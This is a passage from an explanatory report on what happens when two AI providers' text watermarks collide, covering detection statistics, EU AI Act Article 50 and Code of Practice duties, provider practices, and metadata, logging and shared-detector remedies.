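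A shared mark also cannot identify which provider wrote a text, or whether a second provider rewrote it. In principle, each provider could add its own mark alongside the shared one. The two marks would then split the entropy of each token, and nobody has measured how well that would work.

### The cost of searching for many marks

Without a common mark, someone with a text of unknown origin can run one test for each possible source. *ByteMark* includes an experiment on human-written text in which the detector tried six tokenizers and reported a watermark if any test was positive. Each test had an FPR of 1%. For both KGW and SynthID-Text, the combined FPR was 5.8%, close to the 5.85% expected from six independent tests (1 − 0.99⁶).

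The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted rate by six, so that each test has an FPR of about 0.17%. This keeps the total at or below 1%, even if the tests are not independent. Under the normal approximation, the z threshold rises from 2.33 to about 2.94. Because z grows with the square root of length, a text that barely passed at the old threshold would need to be about 60% longer. With 100 tests, the threshold would be 3.72 and the text would need to be about 2.6 times as long.

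The experiment used six tokenizers with a single scheme, but the same correction applies to marks from six companies, so the statistical penalty is manageable. Making sure the search includes the right key and tokenizer is harder, because companies may keep them private. If either is missing, a negative result does not show that the text is unmarked.

### Why images are different

Image watermarks overlap more easily. Petrov and colleagues found that separate marks can coexist in one image, and later tests have supported this. In *Signpost Watermarking*, Agarwal, Asnani and Collomosse (2026) applied six image marks in pairs, in both orders, and measured the share of the first mark's message that was still readable. In 24 of the 30 combinations, the second mark lowered this share by less than two percentage points. The largest drop was 27 points.

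One of the six was a "signpost" that Agarwal and colleagues trained to stay readable under other marks. Its message encodes which other watermark is present, so a detector would not have to search for all of them. The same idea might work for text, but the signpost would use up some of the entropy that the main mark needs.

In *WARP*, Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) tested 26 methods for marking finished images and found that, for most of them, applying the same method a second time effectively removed the first mark. If the method used a key, the first mark could survive when the second pass used a different key. Marks built in while the image was being generated were almost immune to marks added later.

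These results do not transfer directly to text. Even a 256 by 256 pixel image has almost 200,000 colour values, and a watermark can shift many of them slightly without a visible effect. A second watermark adds more small shifts and leaves most of the picture as it was. A 200-token text has only 200 choices, and a model can only keep or replace each word. Replacing a word removes whatever it contributed to the first watermark.

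Paraphrasing a text is more like having an AI model redraw an image than like adding a second mark to it. Abud and colleagues found that redrawing did the most damage of the attacks they tried, especially to marks added to finished images. Using the same method twice is also a danger for images, because the second pass often writes a new message over the old one. This does not apply to a second ByteMark pass with the same key, which has no different message to write and so renews the signal.

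## What overlapping watermarks mean for provenance rules

Watermark collisions are likely to become more common because European law now requires companies to mark AI-generated text. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act applies to providers, the companies that develop an AI system and put it on the market under their own name. Their systems' output must carry a machine-readable mark and be detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The obligation began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's Q&A page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

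### What the rules require for text

The law requires marking methods to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", as quoted in *Provenance, Not Proof*, a United Nations University analysis. Costs and the state of the art also affect what is required. If a provider's watermark disappears after another model rewrites the text, that alone probably doesn't show that the provider broke the law.

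The article, reproduced in Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), also exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the input or its meaning. According to Garina's *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines generally excluded spellchecking, grammar correction and format conversion from the rules. Such light edits do little harm to an earlier watermark. Paraphrasing is a harder case because it keeps the meaning but replaces many of the words. If a paraphrasing tool qualified for the exemption, it could damage the first watermark without adding its own.

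A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in June 2026, sets out specific measures for meeting the law's requirements. The Commission has confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that do not sign it must show that their own methods are adequate.

For most content, the Code requires at least two kinds of mark, usually signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, providers must watermark such text when it is longer than 200 tokens. The texts in Luo and colleagues' experiments had at most 128 tokens, so they would have been exempt.

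The Code also requires signatories to keep some of the marks they find in content that their systems transform. The wording, reprinted in CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), covers only "existing metadata markings", and only where keeping them is feasible and open standards make them recognisable. The law firms Bristows and DLA Piper describe the duty the same way, DLA Piper in more detail in *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026). A text watermark is not metadata, and a company without the key cannot recognise it. A signatory therefore doesn't breach this duty if its model erases another company's text watermark during an ordinary translation.

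Under two further commitments that DLA Piper describes, providers must forbid users from intentionally removing marks and must not sell or promote tools meant to circumvent them. These commitments address deliberate removal, so they don't cover accidental collisions either.

Rules outside Europe protect text watermarks little more than European rules do. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, cover text and forbid malicious removal of labels. But they require the hidden label to be in a file's metadata and only encourage watermarks. California's AI Transparency Act requires marks in images, video and audio but not in text.

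### Which companies watermark text

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the part of the Code for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the Commission's list, though the law applies to anyone who offers a covered system in the EU. Signing does not mean that a company already watermarks text.

Google tested SynthID-Text on live Gemini traffic, and users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers showed no statistically significant difference. UNU, citing industry coverage, says Google uses SynthID across text, images, audio and video.

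Anthropic announced its version of SynthID-Text for Claude in August 2026 and applies it worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. It has since extended the watermark to several older models, but still lists four of them, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, as only partially supported. In Sonnet 4.6, the watermark may be unreliable when a developer changes the sampling settings. Text from Claude may therefore lack a detectable watermark even before anyone edits it.

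OpenAI's watermarking focused mainly on images and audio in August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. Bristows describes a combination of signed metadata, SynthID watermarks and a public verification tool. If a model without a text watermark rewrites a Claude draft, Claude's mark may disappear without a new one replacing it. If Claude rewrites that model's draft instead, only Claude's mark would be present.

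Anthropic says its detector can estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved in a text, but cannot identify another company's watermark. A translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark, and the detector cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

Most people cannot run this test. The detector is in private preview for regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Businesses that must check marks on their own Claude output can also apply. According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), the Code permits such limits for text because text watermarks are less reliable. A reader who sees a suspicious article may have to ask someone else to check it, and that person may have access to only one company's detector.

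### Reading the results of two detectors

Suppose company A's model drafts an article and company B's model rewrites it. An investigator who doesn't know this history runs both companies' detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%. The table lists what the investigator can infer from each result and some other histories that would produce it.

| Mark found | Reasonable inference | Other possible histories |
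|---|---|---|
| A and B | Both models very probably contributed | B drafted and A rewrote, or a person combined passages from both |
| A only | A's model probably contributed | A rewrote a person's draft, or a model without a watermark edited the text last |
| B only | B's model probably contributed | B wrote the whole text, or rewrote a person's draft |
| Neither | Very little | A person wrote the text, or a model without a watermark did |

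No detection result identifies who first wrote a text or who last processed it. When both marks were present in the experiments, the stronger one had not always been added last. In the weak KGW pair with LLaMA-2 as the rewriter, the detectors found the first mark more often than the second (52.8% compared with 19.8%). With a strong KGW rewriter, they found the second mark more often.

With the same weak pair, the other results could often mislead an investigator. Those two rates mean that at least 33% of the texts had only the first mark, which might suggest that B's model never processed them. Between 27.4% and 47.2% had neither mark, even though two watermarked models had processed every text.

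When Qwen2-7B rewrote the texts, at least 77.9% of them had only the second watermark. An investigator who treated that mark as proof of authorship would attribute all those drafts to the wrong model.

If both companies use SynthID-Text, the result depends on how much of the draft B changes. With a four-token context, a proofreader that changes 5% of the tokens at random would preserve about 77% of the positions that carry A's signal, while a paraphraser that keeps 60% of the tokens would preserve only about 8%. More of the signal would probably survive real edits, because they tend to cluster and leave longer passages intact. Still, detectors would be likely to find only A's watermark after proofreading and only B's after a thorough rewrite.

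How much weight an investigator should give a result also depends on how common AI text is in the material. Suppose a newspaper checks 1,000 articles, of which 100 went through both models and people wrote the other 900 without AI. If the detectors find at least one watermark in 60 of the AI-processed articles and wrongly flag about 18 of the others, about 77% of the flagged articles involve AI. Of the 922 articles with no detected watermark, 40 went through both models. A negative result therefore lowers the probability of AI involvement from 10% to about 4%, which is useful for sorting a large number of articles but not for clearing any one of them.

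Finding both marks is much stronger evidence. If the detectors make errors independently, both would wrongly flag the same human text once in 10,000 cases. But this calculation covers only chance errors. UNU describes ETH Zurich research in which an attacker could forge a watermark on human-written text more than 80% of the time, for under $50. If someone has a motive to frame a company or a writer, even a very high score needs supporting evidence.

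### Tracing a text and detecting AI involvement

Whether collision undermines the European rules depends on what the watermark is meant to do. Collision can prevent it from tracing a text to its source. Suppose someone drafts a false news story with company A's model and translates it with Claude. A's watermark would probably disappear, and the only detectable watermark would point to Anthropic. Company A could no longer show that its model wrote the draft, and a negative test wouldn't prove that it didn't. Anthropic might be blamed for a story that its model only translated. Claude's watermark also holds no information about the user or the conversation.

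But Article 50(2) requires that people can detect a system's output as artificially generated *or manipulated*, not that they can tell which model came first. In this example, Claude's mark meets that requirement. PPC Land reports that the Commission's final guidelines likewise focus on the artificial origin of content and not on who created it. On this reading, replacing an old mark with a new one is not a failure, since each provider is responsible for marking what its own system produces.

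This second reading works well when the last model rewrites thoroughly and leaves a strong watermark. For example, a rewriter with a strong KGW watermark erased most of the upstream company's evidence, but anyone with the downstream key could still tell that AI was involved.

When both watermarks are weak and neither detector finds anything, the text isn't detectable as AI output. Both companies might still have done everything that was technically feasible, so neither would necessarily have broken the law. A legal argument that the second provider has met its duty doesn't help a fact-checker who gets two negative results.

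Weak watermarks might be a smaller problem for Google and Anthropic, since non-distortionary SynthID-Text shouldn't add to the damage from ordinary rewriting. But the collision experiments don't include detection rates for this pair.

The second reading also depends on the last model having a watermark. The European Commission (2026) states in its guidelines that open-source AI *systems* must comply with Article 50. But a developer that releases only a model under an open-source licence, not a complete system, has no duty to mark the output. The Commission only encourages such developers to build in marking. Someone could privately use such a model to rewrite a watermarked draft and end up with unmarked text. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) named open-weight models and the integrity of the provenance chain among four areas where the Code's second draft needed strengthening.

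A surviving downstream mark can also mislead readers in the other direction. Axios points out that a press office might write its own release and use Claude only to clean it up or translate it. If enough of Claude's wording remains, the detector will flag the release. The flag correctly indicates AI involvement, but it doesn't show who had the ideas or wrote the first version, which a school or an employer needs to know to judge whether a person did their own work.

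### Metadata, logs and shared detection

Signed metadata avoids collision because it doesn't depend on word choice. Each company that processes a file can add its own record and leave earlier ones intact, and the signature makes later changes to a record detectable. According to CEPIC's reprint, the Code encourages signatories to include information about origin "across workflows". For a document that stays in one file, these records could establish the order of processing, which two watermarks cannot.

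Signed metadata is almost useless for text that someone copies from a chat window into an email, because the metadata isn't copied with the words. Converting a file to a new format, re-saving it or taking a screenshot can also remove the record. Anthropic attaches signed records to supported files such as PNG and JPEG images, and relies on the watermark for text.

A provider can log its outputs, or fingerprints of them (short codes calculated from the content), and later compare them with a suspicious text. Because the logs are stored separately from the text, they can remain usable after the text is copied. An ordinary cryptographic fingerprint no longer matches if a single character changes. To find a paraphrase, the provider would have to search for similar wording or meaning, which could also match text that a person wrote independently.

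Logs could be especially useful in a collision because the second company receives the first company's text before changing it. If A logged its model producing a passage on Monday, and B logged a user submitting the same passage on Tuesday, the investigator would know that A's model handled the passage first. Even then, A's model might have been rewriting a human draft. To check, the investigator would need A to have kept the user's input as well as its model's output.

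That is a lot of private text to store, and companies would have to search each other's records or give an investigator access to both. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider has a log. The Code moved away from this approach during drafting. Its first version allowed providers to rely on fingerprints or logs where neither metadata nor watermarking was reliable, with text as an example, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. In the final version, fingerprints and logs are optional, according to Freshfields, and cannot replace the required marks, according to DLA Piper.

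Shared detection is the remedy that the Code does require. Signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027, so that people can check content without visiting each provider in turn. Freshfields lists four ways to comply:

- a public, industry-standard interface that sends a query to the relevant detector
- a publicly readable signpost in the content that indicates which detector to use
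- a shared detector run by a group of signatories
- another solution that works comparably well

A second model that rewrites the text could erase a signpost, because a signpost inside plain text is itself a watermark. If the second model added its own signpost, the user would go straight to that model's detector and might never learn that the first model's mark was still partly there. A service that queries every participating detector would report both marks. It would need stricter thresholds to limit false positives, but companies could keep their keys private, unlike with ByteMark.

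A shared detection service should report a separate result for each provider and how strong the evidence is. A single verdict of "AI-generated" would not show whether the text carries one watermark or two. The service would also need to state which providers took part. It cannot recover a watermark signal that rewriting has destroyed.

The best time to look for the upstream mark is before the second model changes the text. In principle, B could send a user's draft to a shared detector, find A's watermark while it was still strong, and record the result. The Code's duty to retain metadata doesn't require this, and many users would object if B passed their drafts to other companies. PPC Land reports that detection services must delete submitted text immediately after testing it, which would reduce the privacy risk. B would still need a way to keep the result after the user copied the text elsewhere.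 It could use a log, which would create its own privacy risks, or add a second signal to its watermark, which would weaken the main one.
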